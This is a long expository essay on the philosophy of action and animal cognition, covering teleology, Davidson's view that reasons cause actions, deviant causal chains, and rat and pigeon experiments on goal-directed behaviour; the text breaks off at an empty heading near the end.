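# Do goals have to be represented inside an agent to explain what it does?

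## What is asked when behaviour is explained by a goal

A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or goal) accounts for something by citing an end that it serves. Such explanations are common in everyday talk and in science. We say that a woman walks to the shop to buy milk, or that a swallow flies south to reach warmer country. In *Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of goals and functions, Tugby gives the example of bees that huddle together for the sake of keeping warm. Tugby counts phrases such as "in order to" and "for the sake of" as teleological simply because they relate a means to an end, even when nobody supposes that the thing described is a purposeful agent.

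Behaviour is goal-directed when it happens for the sake of some outcome, rather than merely having that outcome. A mouse running through dry leaves makes a noise, but it does not run in order to make one. Philosophers disagree about what this difference consists in. Some hold that something inside the agent, either a desire for the outcome or a representation of it, must help to produce the behaviour. Others think it is enough that the behaviour is systematically oriented toward the outcome, or that it occurs because it serves the outcome. They disagree most about insects, thermostats and computer programs, which do not obviously have desires.

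### A mouse in a maze

Suppose a hungry mouse turns left at a junction in a maze and reaches a piece of cheese a few seconds later. An onlooker who asks why it turned left may be told "in order to reach the cheese". It is easy to confuse several questions here.

One question is which facts about the mouse, its history or its surroundings make it true that its goal is the cheese, rather than exercise or the shelter of the left-hand wall. The answer should also hold for the mouse before it reached the junction, and for a mouse that turned right by mistake.

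An agent can have a goal without that goal explaining a particular action, even one that serves the goal. A mouse that is after the cheese may turn left because a noise on the right startled it. The turn brings the mouse nearer to the cheese, but the mouse did not turn left in order to reach it.

A physiologist may instead want to know what mechanism produced the turn: which receptors fired, where the signals went, and which muscles contracted. That account could be complete without mentioning goals. Even so, Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, thinks that a teleological explanation can cover the same causal ground as a mechanical one and still not be replaceable by it. Jonathan Bennett is stricter. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he observes that a single physical account matches everything a thermostat does "for the sake of" the right temperature, and he concludes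 that in such a case the physical account should prevail and the goal explanation is false. For Bennett, a genuine goal explanation needs a range of behaviour that one goal unifies and no single mechanistic generalisation covers. A mouse that turned left at every junction, whatever lay beyond, would fail his test. One that turned left from one starting box and right from another, climbed over a barrier, and ended at the cheese each time would be much more likely to pass.

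How an observer can tell that the mouse has the goal is yet another question, and Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, complains that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel confused it with the question of what having a goal is. The biologist Ernst Mayr had proposed that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program inside the organism guides it. Nagel objected that we cannot observe the program, so that our judgements about goals must rest on something else, and he looked for a definition in terms of behaviour. Okasha's answer is that watching the behaviour may well be how we tell, while the program is what makes the process goal-directed. (He rejects Mayr's program for other reasons, chiefly that the genome is too responsive to its environment to be a fixed set of instructions.)

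### How a later event could explain an earlier one

The mouse reaches the cheese after it turns. If reaching the cheese explained the turn in the way that a spark explains an explosion, the future would have to act on the past. Pasnau finds this worry among the objections that Thomas Aquinas set himself in the *Summa theologiae*, some four centuries before Spinoza. The objection is that an end cannot be a cause, because a cause comes first and an end comes last. In the twentieth century, Mayr still listed backward causation among the reasons why teleological notions remain controversial in biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). He also listed the complaint that they attribute the work of a mind where there is none. The most natural way to answer the worry about time is to bring in a mind, but that invites this second complaint.

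Tugby thinks that the worry about time rests on a misunderstanding, because a teleological explanation does not entail that the outcome ever comes about. A knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, in which case there is no future cutting to act as a cause. If someone removes the cheese from the maze just after the mouse turns left, it is still true that the mouse turned left in order to reach it. The explanation therefore cannot depend on the mouse reaching the cheese.

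This removes the backward causation but leaves open what the words "in order to reach the cheese" add if the arrival does not explain the turn.

One standard answer is that the mouse turns because of a desire for the cheese, or a representation of reaching it, which exists before the turn and so can cause it. Aquinas, replying to an objection he had raised himself, said that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's thoughts. Pasnau notes that one might take this reply as conceding that the end itself causes nothing. The best-known modern version of the answer is Donald Davidson's view that beliefs and desires cause actions.

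The alternative is to say that the words describe what kind of behaviour the turn is. On this view, the mouse turns left because left turns at this junction lead to cheese. The layout of the maze already makes that true when the mouse turns, so this explanation also doesn't require a future event to cause the turn. The classic statement is Larry Wright's formula, on which behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about the goal.

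Both answers leave something to explain. If the turn occurs because it serves the end, we need to know how a general fact about where left turns lead can affect what this mouse does. Perhaps the mouse repeats left turns because earlier ones led to cheese, or perhaps something in the mouse adjusts its path to the layout as it goes. Those who appeal to a present inner state have to say what makes that state a desire for *cheese*, and Stout doubts that they can do so independently of purposeful activity. On his account, we attribute intentions to a system only because we can already attribute purposeful activity to it. If he is right, we cannot start from intentions to explain what purposeful activity is.

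### Internalist and externalist theories

Woodfield (1976) studied the use of purposes, goals, ends and functions to describe human, animal and machine behaviour, and divided theories of the subject into externalist and internalist ones. On an externalist theory, we can identify and explain goal-directed behaviour by its outward form alone, for instance by what the mouse does from various starting points. On an internalist theory, we must also refer to processes inside the mouse. A theory that explains the mouse's behaviour by the past success of left turns relies on history as well as outward form, but it is closer to the externalist theories because it doesn't require anything in particular to be in the mouse's head.

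Woodfield took the internalist side. As Okasha reports his view, our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve a goal, and a broader concept covers any process that comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. The broader concept would cover the mouse's behaviour even if mice do not, strictly, want things. Nagel thought that the analogy did not extend far enough. He considered a tadpole's development into a frog a clear case of a goal-directed process, but could see no useful sense in which a complex of genetic material in the tadpole resembles a desire. His objection works only if one agrees that growing into a frog is the same sort of thing as heading for the cheese. Okasha suspects that the resemblance may lie in our reaction to the two processes and not in the processes themselves.

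Stout uses the same two words for a contrast between reasons. In his example, "Boris returned the jacket because he could not afford it," the reason given is a fact about Boris's finances, independent of his mental life, and Stout calls such an explanation externalist. Many philosophers would say that the real reason was that Boris *thought* he could not afford the jacket, since he would have acted the same way whether or not he was right. Stout calls this move the internalist shift. It turns the original explanation into a compound one, in which the fact explains the belief and the belief explains the action. For the mouse, the shift replaces "there is cheese to the left" with "it takes there to be cheese to the left". Stout accepts that beliefs and desires can be causes, but he denies that an explanation in terms of them lies at the core of every explanation in terms of facts.

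The two contrasts do not line up exactly. Mayr's program is inside the organism, which makes his theory internalist by Woodfield's standard, yet it involves no belief or desire for Stout's shift to appeal to. (The label has also found a newer use in biology. Daniel McShea and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, call their theory externalist because a larger physical field around a system directs it, as a gradient of gene expression directs the cells of an embryo.)

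An externalist can accept that many states in the mouse's brain affect what it does. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* makes this point about human action by contrasting "Mentalists" such as Davidson with "Teleologists" such as Stout. Both can agree that beliefs are causal factors, and that a person would not have acted as he did without them. They disagree about why a given consideration counts as the person's reason. Mentalists think it counts because it is the content of a mental state on which he acts, while Teleologists think it counts because it has to be true for the action to work in the normal way.

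### Goals and functions

The heart's function is to pump blood, but it does not follow that the heart has a goal. Okasha gives the example of a stag's antlers: we can sensibly ask what they are for, but not what their goal is. Any biological trait can have a function, whereas goals belong to behaviour and other processes. We can usually restate a behaviour's goal as the organism's own, but we cannot always restate a function this way. For example, the goal of a swallow's migration can be described as the swallow's goal in flying south.

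When behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two often coincide. If a bird dances to win a mate, Okasha observes, it seems to make no difference whether we call winning a mate the function of the dance or its goal. Wright argued that the two can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He said experiments with artificial light show that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, while the function is to maintain a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology (the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators) but agrees that a function can be something that merely accompanies the goal. He is less persuaded that it can be a later consequence of the goal. If eating keeps the mouse alive, and reaching the cheese leads to eating, then reaching the cheese also benefits the mouse, and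 which link in the chain we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

The distinction between functions and goals matters because philosophers have tried to explain each in terms of the other. Tugby favours a theory on which a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system. Anyone who accepts that theory cannot also define the system's goals by the functions of its behaviour without circularity. According to Stout, Woodfield separated the two by holding that functional descriptions concern things that happen because they are good, while purposive descriptions concern things that happen because someone or something believes them to be good. On that view, the two kinds of description share little more than their grammar. Stout resists the split, since he wants a single externalist notion to be central.

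### Representing and merely correlating

An internal goal-representation is a state inside the agent that stands for the outcome and helps to produce and steer the behaviour. A state needs much less than this to correlate with the outcome. As the mouse nears the cheese, the smell gets stronger and the mouse's pulse may well quicken. An observer could then estimate the distance to the cheese from the animal's heart rate, but nobody would conclude that the pulse represents the cheese.

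One mark of a representation is that it can be wrong. If a pulse fails to quicken near the cheese, that failure is not a mistake about where the cheese is. Stout quotes Ruth Millikan, who compares beliefs with hearts. She holds that each is the kind of thing it is because of what its evolutionary history makes it *supposed* to do, which is why a belief can be false just as a heart can be malformed. Stout thinks Millikan may be right about hearts but finds the extension to minds speculative. Though he disputes her account of error, he agrees that a theory of mental states has to allow for it.

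A representation of the *goal* must also play a particular role. In one way Okasha describes, the system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares it with how things actually are, and then changes how things are. In a thermostat, the dial setting comes closest to playing this role, while the bend of the metal strip only registers the room's current temperature. Similarly, a mouse could have an accurate map of the maze, and know its place on the map, without any state that marks the cheese as the place to get to. The representation need not be conscious. Okasha notes that cognitive science routinely posits representations that belong to subsystems of an organism and of which the organism is unaware.

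Behaviour alone can suggest a representation that is not there. Portia spiders hunt by making detours around obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way. They seem to scan the terrain before setting out, which looks like planning. Yet in experiments that Okasha takes from Louise Barrett's work, the spider follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines. Such lines coincide with a path to the prey in the spider's surroundings, so the rule works without any stored picture of a route.

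### Three claims about the mouse

With these distinctions in hand, "the mouse is after the cheese" can mean any of the following, in rising order of strength.

1. The mouse has a goal: it behaves as it does for the sake of reaching the cheese.
2. The mouse has a mental state, such as a desire, directed at the cheese.
3. That mental state involves a distinct inner representation of reaching the cheese, which helps to produce and steer what the mouse does.

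One can hold that the mouse has a goal without holding that it has a desire or an intention. Bennett treats "goal" as the genus and "desire" and "intention" as species within it, and he thinks that getting the structure of the genus right matters far more than distinguishing the species. Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells, supports the same view. The spider controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have an aim for the spider, whether or not we would say it has a desire. Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs or desires. Anyone who agrees with him, but still thinks that the mouse turned left in order to reach the cheese, has to distinguish the mouse's goal from any belief or desire.

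The step from a desire to a distinct representation is easier to miss, because we tend to picture a human desire as an item in the head. But Stout holds that what it is for a person to have an intention depends on how that person would behave in an indefinite range of hypothetical situations. If desires are like that, the mouse could want the cheese even if no separable part of its brain represented getting it. The word "distinct" in the third claim rules this out. Conversely, a subsystem might contain a goal-representation without the animal having any desire, so the third claim is stronger than the second only because the representation it describes belongs to the mouse's own mental state.

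Writers on animals use "goal-directed" for claims of different strength, so they can seem to disagree when they do not. An insect flying toward a light is goal-directed by the standards of Mayr and Nagel. Okasha points out that the same insect is the stock example of behaviour that is *not* goal-directed in the study of animal cognition, where researchers reserve the term for behaviour that stems from something like beliefs and desires.

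## Davidson's view that beliefs and desires cause actions

Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), that reasons explain actions by causing them. When we say that a man went to the shop because he wanted milk, the want does seem to be part of what made him go, but many philosophers in the 1950s thought this appearance was misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, they held that reasons are not causes, because a causal explanation brings an event under a law, whereas a reason shows how an action fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour. Philosophers call Davidson's view causalism, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for reviving it, to the point that many now take it for an obvious truth.

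### The primary reason

Davidson holds that to explain an action by a reason, we have to say what about the action appealed to the agent. So whenever someone acts for a reason, he has a favourable attitude to actions of a certain kind and believes that his action is of that kind. Together, the attitude and the belief are the primary reason for the action. Davidson calls the favourable attitude a "pro attitude", a term that covers desires, moral convictions, aesthetic principles and passing whims. Someone can have a pro attitude to an action without judging it worth doing. For example, a man may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint and never think it a good idea, even as he gives in.

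When we explain an action, we seldom mention both the belief and the desire behind it. A sailor who says he is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing doesn't need to add that he wants to stop it. Often we mention neither and cite a fact instead, as when I explain why I stepped on your toes by saying that you stepped on mine. Davidson argues in a couple of sentences that this fact explains my action only if I believe it, and that the belief would explain my action even if it were false. Stout calls this move the internalist shift.

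His best-known example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, the man also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it was not his reason for alerting the prowler, since he had none. A reason therefore explains an action only under some descriptions. If it explained the action under every description, it would follow, absurdly, that he alerted the prowler because he wanted the light on.

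A reason therefore explains an action only under a description. A pair of attitudes is an agent's primary reason for an action under a given description only if he favours actions with some property and believes that the action, under that description, has that property. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, concludes from this that the difference between intentional and unintentional action lies in what the agent believes and wants. The man wanted light and knew that the switch would provide it, but he had no wish to warn anyone and did not know that he was doing so.

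The object of the man's desire is general rather than a particular event, since any of an indefinite number of ways of turning on the light would satisfy him. He can also want to turn on the light and fail. If the bulb has blown, he still flips the switch in order to turn on the light, just as the mouse can turn left for cheese that someone has removed.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Davidson considers a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will help him do it. It does not follow that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, since he might be exercising only to please a friend. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. Davidson proposes that when someone does act for a reason, that primary reason causes the action.

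The point is clearer when two reasons favour the same action. In another of Davidson's examples, someone who poisons Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive was at work, particularly as one is so much more flattering. Comparing the motives with the deed will not settle the matter, because either would make sense of it. If the poisoner acted on only one of them, the difference must lie in how the motives were connected to the deed. Causation can provide that difference, since one motive may have caused the poisoning and the other not.

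This reasoning has become known as Davidson's challenge, which is to explain, without appealing to causes, the difference between having a reason and acting for that reason. Davidson claims that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", only the causal account promises to explain the connection between a reason and an action. Speaks likewise takes the lack of a real alternative to be the main argument for the causal account. This argument doesn't prove that only causation could explain the difference, and its strength depends on how good the non-causal explanations are. Philosophers such as Scott Sehon have since proposed some.

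In 1963, the alternative to Davidson's view was that a reason explains an action by redescribing it and so placing it in a pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. We understand the movement once we see it as signalling. Davidson agrees, but asks what the pattern is. Suppose it is that the driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. All of that could be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave to a friend. If we stipulate instead that he raised his arm *in order to* signal, the pattern does explain the movement, but only because it already contains the relation we wanted to understand.

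Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, complains that Davidson does little to identify the effective reason. Davidson picks whichever of the agent's reasons gives the most plausible explanation and calls it the cause, which is not very informative. This is a fair complaint about how informative the theory is in a particular case, but it is a weaker objection to the argument. The argument concerns what the difference between the poisoner's two motives consists in, and there may be such a difference even if nobody can discover it. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, objects to Davidson's answer itself. She thinks the answer has made it harder to see what place the agent's own reasons have in explaining an action.

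### The objection that reasons and actions are logically connected

Melden and others argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. We can hardly say what the desire to turn on the light is without mentioning turning on the light. Davidson answers several versions of this objection separately.

In one version of the objection, giving the reason merely redescribes the action, so there is only one event, and causation requires two. Davidson replies that we often redescribe events in terms of their causes. Calling a man's injury a burn, for example, redescribes it by its cause, but the injury and the heat that caused it are still two things.

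Another version of the objection is that causal statements are empirical, whereas statements linking reasons to actions are true by virtue of their meaning. But if a fire had a cause, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true and still reports a causal relation. Davidson argues that the truth of a causal statement depends on which events it is about, and that the words we choose to describe those events determine whether it is trivial or informative.

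On the most interesting version, wanting to turn on the light just *means* being disposed to do whatever one believes will turn it on. Explaining the action by citing the want would then be like explaining that sugar dissolved because it was soluble. Davidson points out that even this gives some information, because "placing it in water caused it to dissolve" does not entail that the thing was water-soluble. He also denies that desires are such simple dispositions. Solubility has a single test, whereas a desire also shows itself in feelings and in actions for which it is not a reason.

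These replies show that a conceptual connection does not rule out a causal one, but they leave open what the cause is like. Davidson concedes that explaining why the sugar dissolved by its crystal structure would be far more interesting, and he names no counterpart of that structure for desire.

Others objected that beliefs and desires are standing states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replied that we often cite states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. When the explanation requires an event, the onset of a state is often enough. The driver wants to arrive safely during the whole journey, but he signals when he notices his turn coming up.

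Another worry is that I can usually say why I did something without observing myself or collecting evidence, which is not how we normally find out about causes. Davidson replies that we are sometimes wrong about our reasons, as the poisoner may be, and that we can know one thing caused another without inferring it from repeated cases. Speaks accepts that this shows our knowledge of our reasons is compatible with their being causes, but thinks it does nothing to explain how we have such knowledge.

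### Causes without psychological laws

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré made a different point. According to David Hume, calling one event the cause of another implies that similar events will have similar effects. But when we say that a man did something because he was threatened, we don't imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances.

Davidson thinks it is hopeless to answer the objection by having psychologists refine rough laws about threats. What we later single out as *the* reason for an action was one consideration among many when the agent acted, and no refinement of a law about a single desire would let us predict how the agent would weigh it against the others. He therefore accepts the objectors' premise that we lack predictive laws connecting reasons to actions, but denies that it follows that reasons aren't causes. I can be certain that a rock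 broke a window because I saw it happen, even if I know no law for predicting which blows will break which windows.

Davidson says Hume's principle may mean that "A caused B" implies a law stated in the very terms we used for A and B, or only that a law covers the two events under *some* description. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody should look for a law about events reported on those pages, but laws of physics may well cover both events. In the same way, the laws that cover a desire and the action it causes may be neurological, chemical or physical laws that don't contain the words "desire" and "action".

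Davidson developed this reply into a theory, anomalous monism, in "Mental Events" (1970). It combines three principles that appear to conflict: mental events cause physical events and have physical causes; wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers them; and no strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events as such. The principles are consistent because causation holds between events however we describe them, while laws apply to events only as described in certain terms. If my desire causes my arm to move, some strict law covers the two events. That law cannot be psychological, so it must be physical, and the desire (or its onset) must have a physical description. Every mental event that interacts with physical events is therefore a physical event.

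Davidson thinks there are no strict laws about the mental because, when we attribute beliefs and desires to a person, we have to make them come out broadly consistent and rational, and physical theory has no such requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates one consequence with Davidson's example of a man who wants an acorn omelette. We may say that he will eat one if he gets the chance and no other desire overrides this one. But we can't check in advance that the condition holds, as we can with a falling body, and what he does is part of our evidence about what he wanted.

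Critics have complained that Davidson gave no real argument for the principle that a strict law covers every causal relation. More seriously, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many have thought that anomalous monism leaves the mental causally inert. If the laws that govern my arm involve only physical features, the fact that an event was a desire *for light* seems to make no difference to how my arm moves. Davidson continued to defend the theory, and on his view the question is partly misconceived, since events cause things however we describe them. Even so, when we say that someone acted because he wanted light, we mean that what he wanted mattered to what he did. A desire for light could cause the right movement even if its being a desire for light played no proper part in causing it.

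### The climber

Davidson himself gave the standard example in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. The climber had a primary reason for loosening his hold, and it caused him to do so, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

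The example does not contradict the 1963 paper, where Davidson said that his two conditions were not together sufficient. Speaks states the remaining claim as a one-way conditional: a person does something intentionally *only if* he favours actions with some property, he believes that this action has it, and this attitude and belief cause him to do it. We could turn this into a definition by adding that they must cause it "in the right way", but then we have to say what the right way is.

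The incomplete definition is a serious problem because it affects the answer to Davidson's challenge, which was to say what separates having a reason from acting for it. The climber has a reason, and the reason causes his movement, yet he does not act for it. So causation alone cannot be the difference. Speaks asks whether the causalist's "because" is now as unexplained as that of his opponents. A causalist can answer that a cause is still necessary, but he can no longer argue that his account explains the connection while all the others leave it unexplained.

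In other cases the causal chain deviates outside the body. Davidson takes one such case from Daniel Bennett (not the Jonathan Bennett of the thermostat example). A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. John Bishop calls cases like the climber's "basic" deviance and cases like the gunman's "non-basic". The gunman shot intentionally, whereas the climber performed no intentional action.

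It does not help to add that the climber's belief and desire made him *want* to loosen his hold. Davidson notes that we would then have to ask how they caused this want, and how the want caused the loosening. Adding an intention does not help either because, as Keil observes, we can retell the story so that the climber loses control of his hands just after forming the intention to let go.

### Proposed repairs

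The gunman's case suggests that the events must follow the agent's plan. He expected the bullet to kill the man, and his plan did not involve the pigs. David Armstrong similarly required the causal chain to match the agent's practical reasoning, at least roughly. Keil objects that hardly anything happens exactly as planned, and that plans leave out most details. He uses Carl Ginet's example of a footballer who shoots at goal and scores even though the goalkeeper's touch slightly deflects the ball. The player surely scored intentionally, so this proposal needs a way to distinguish harmless departures from serious ones.

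Christopher Peacocke and Bishop tried to solve the problem by requiring the movement to be *sensitive* to the content of the intention, so that if the agent had intended something slightly different, the movement would have differed to match. This seems right about the climber. If he had thought of paying the rope out slowly, or of letting go with only his left hand, his fright would have loosened his grip in much the same way, whereas a climber letting go on purpose would have moved as he intended. Brewer similarly argues that the climber's belief and desire cause the release, but that the fact that they are reasons for it is causally irrelevant.

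Keil makes two objections to the sensitivity test. The test depends on what the intention is about, so it goes beyond a theory on which causation holds between events however we describe them. The test also requires knowledge that the agent lacks when he deliberates. The second objection seems weak, since a theory can say what makes an action intentional without giving the agent a test to apply beforehand.

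The test also fails to rule out the case of the pigs, because the movement of the gunman's finger is perfectly sensitive to his intention. A climber's nerves could happen to track his thoughts, so that the more rope he thinks of letting out, the more his grip loosens. His movement would then vary with the content of his intention, but he still would not be letting go on purpose.

Perhaps the climber lacks continuous guidance. John Searle required the content of the intention to stay effective throughout the action, and fright interrupts it. Keil replies that a marksman may kill his victim intentionally even though he cannot control the bullet after firing it. The requirement is more plausible if we confine it to bodily movement, but then we need to know what guidance is. If it means that the *agent* controls the movement, it presupposes the notion of agency that causalists set out to explain.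 If it means only that some feedback mechanism corrects the movement, the reflexes that keep the climber balanced would count as guidance, although they are not his actions.

Alfred Mele, as Keil reports, answers by looking for the fault in the climber's motor system. The climber's nervousness may prevent his intention from sending signals to the muscles, or prevent the signals from arriving, or his fingers may begin to move and frighten him so that his grip gives way. Mele claims that the climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner in any of these cases. He then imagines agents whose motor systems shut down whenever anything outside interferes with their normal guidance. Such agents could never be counterexamples to causalism, because the unnerved climber would not move at all, or at least would not perform that action. But Mele admits that he has stipulated this, and he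 leaves open whether human beings work the same way. His proposal also does not help with the case of the pigs, since nothing went wrong in the gunman's motor system.

Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for beliefs and desires to cause an action. A list of every condition that excludes deviant chains would give us a strict law about the mental, stating that an intentional action of a certain type follows whenever those conditions hold, and he thinks such laws are impossible. Keil defends Davidson's refusal to give such a list, but his argument creates a problem for causalists. The gunman has no thought of pigs before he fires, so nothing in his intention excludes them. He can specify only afterwards that he did not mean to do it like that, and a later specification cannot be among the causes of the shot.

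### What kind of inner cause Davidson requires

Davidson's causalism requires actions to have mental causes, but it doesn't require each goal to have its own item in the head that pushes the body into action. He has a distinctive view of what it takes to have a belief or a desire.

Davidson argues that we cannot assign beliefs to a person one at a time. Suppose a man answers "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars. His answer shows what he believes only if he understands English, means to answer the question and wants to be truthful. However many conditions we add, we always need another, and it always mentions some further mental state. On Davidson's view, a belief has its content because of its place in a pattern that includes the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions, and we find the pattern by interpreting what the person says and does as a whole.

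The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Davidson's method of interpretation with a visitor to an unfamiliar people who point at a passing rabbit and say "Gavagai". The visitor has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and can do so only by supposing that they are mostly right and mostly consistent. The visitor never looks for a symbol for rabbits in anyone's brain. Daniel Dennett also attributes beliefs and desires by treating a system as rational, but Davidson adds the claim that these attitudes cause the behaviour.

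Anomalous monism fits this picture. On this theory, each mental event with physical causes or effects is a physical event, but desires for light, even those of one person, need not all share a physical feature. In 1963 Davidson even denied that "the intention with which James went to church" refers to any state or event. He later came to think this was partly wrong and that intending is a basic notion, but he still did not require a separate symbol for each thing intended.

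The challenge about reasons does count somewhat against this modest position. Imagine two people who poison Charles in the same circumstances. Both have the same two motives, but one acts out of pity and the other to be rid of him. Davidson holds that there can be no mental difference without a physical one, so the two cases must differ physically. One motive must have been effective in one poisoner but not in the other. But the physical difference could be spread widely through the brain, and it could take another form in another pair of poisoners. Someone who holds that a goal must have a distinct inner representation therefore needs an argument beyond Davidson's case for mental causes.

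## Goals as inner representations and the animal experiments

The strongest internalist view requires more than Davidson did. On this view, behaviour is goal-directed only if the agent represents the outcome, represents the link between its action and that outcome, and acts as it does partly because of both representations. The mouse turns left in order to reach the cheese only if it has inner representations of the cheese as worth having and of turning left as the way to reach it, and the two together produce the turn.

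Woodfield's internalism leads in this direction, because it implies that even a complete description of the mouse's movements leaves out what makes the cheese its goal. But his broader concept, which requires only an inner state suitably like wanting, gives an experimenter no idea what to look for in a mouse.

Psychologists who study animal learning have a more exact definition of goal-directed action. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture slides, quotes it from a 2016 paper by the Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The animal's representation of the action as causing the outcome must interact with its representation of how much the outcome is currently worth to it. Together they must also produce the action in a way that makes it rational. This last condition excludes the case of a rat that gets so excited at the thought of food that it stumbles onto the lever,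 much as Davidson's climber lets go of the rope from fright.

Adopting this definition makes it true by stipulation that goal-directed behaviour involves representations, so experiments can't show that having a goal requires a representation. They can still show whether an animal has representations of this kind and whether its behaviour would be hard to explain without them.

### Two criteria

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a rule they proposed five years earlier. Under this rule, we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action rests on a rational interaction between a desire and an instrumental belief, meaning a belief about what the action brings about. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, presents the rule as two criteria. An animal meets the belief criterion if it shows that it knows how its behaviour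 relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion if it shows that it in some sense wants that outcome.

Each criterion can be tested with an experiment. The experimenter can break the link between the action and the outcome without changing how attractive the outcome is, or make the outcome less attractive without changing the link. An animal that acts for the sake of the outcome, in the strong sense, should perform the action less in both cases.

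Heyes and Dickinson argue that watching an animal in its normal surroundings can't show whether it represents a goal. Evolution has fitted most behaviour to the places where animals live, so it will look rational there whether or not the animal represents anything. To tell the difference, we have to put the animal where its actions no longer have their usual results.

Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, and that pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. An onlooker would naturally say that the bird pecked to get the food. The experimenters then introduced an omission schedule, in which a peck at the signal cancelled the food. Since the bird pecked every time, the signal stopped predicting food, and the pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through two full cycles in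 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal on such a schedule might reasonably keep believing that its approach brings food, because it still gets food some of the time. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks that kept approaching a food bowl succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this gets the pattern wrong, because the pigeon resumes pecking after it has succeeded by *not* pecking. Food that arrives when the bird holds back could hardly strengthen a belief that pecking produces food. The bird's behaviour makes sense if signals of food simply attract pecks, but not if it pecks in order to get food.

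Allen and Bekoff also objected that no experiment can test a belief in isolation, since we can always save the hypothesis by changing some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and say that their criteria have practical value rather than logical force. But they want some conditions under which we would give up a mental explanation. Otherwise, they say, nothing will stop us from using one to explain why sunflowers turn to the light.

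### Spoiling the food

An outcome devaluation experiment makes a reward unattractive after an animal has learned to work for it, then tests whether the animal still does so. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing the lever. In one experiment the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in another the foods strictly alternated within each session.

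Adams and Dickinson then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the procedure. The lever had produced sucrose pellets, and the experimenters paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings the rats ate fewer pellets. For the control group, Adams and Dickinson paired illness with the other food. Both groups had therefore eaten both foods and learned to avoid one, but only the experimental group had learned to avoid the food it had pressed the lever for.

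Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the control group's aversion to its own spoiled food was about as strong, so unequal aversion did not cause the difference in pressing.

The test had to be run without food. If the lever had delivered pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, and they would have pressed less, as with any punished response. Without pellets, they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned afterwards about the pellets.

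An older theory of learning, associated with Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull, does not allow for this. It holds that a reward strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response, so that the sight of the lever makes the animal press, but the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. *Investigating habits* explains that if pressing works like an inflexible reflex that involves no representation of the outcome, changing the outcome should not affect it. The rats' pressing did change, so this theory cannot fully explain their behavior.

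Later experimenters often use two actions and two rewards, so each rat serves as its own comparison. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers for different foods and then ate one of the foods until they were full. In the first five minutes of the test, when neither lever produced anything, the rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten than on the other one (*F*(1,27) = 26.33, *p* < 0.001). The effect appeared in all three treatment groups, with or without cocaine. A general loss of appetite or energy would have reduced pressing on both levers, so these rats must have retained which lever went with which food.

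The change can also be quite specific, and it can be an increase. Experimenters have trained thirsty rats to make several responses whose outcomes differed only in a minor feature of flavour. When the experimenters paired one flavour with illness, the rats made fewer of the responses that had produced it, and when they paired a flavour with sucrose, the rats made more of the responses that had produced that flavour.

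### Breaking the link

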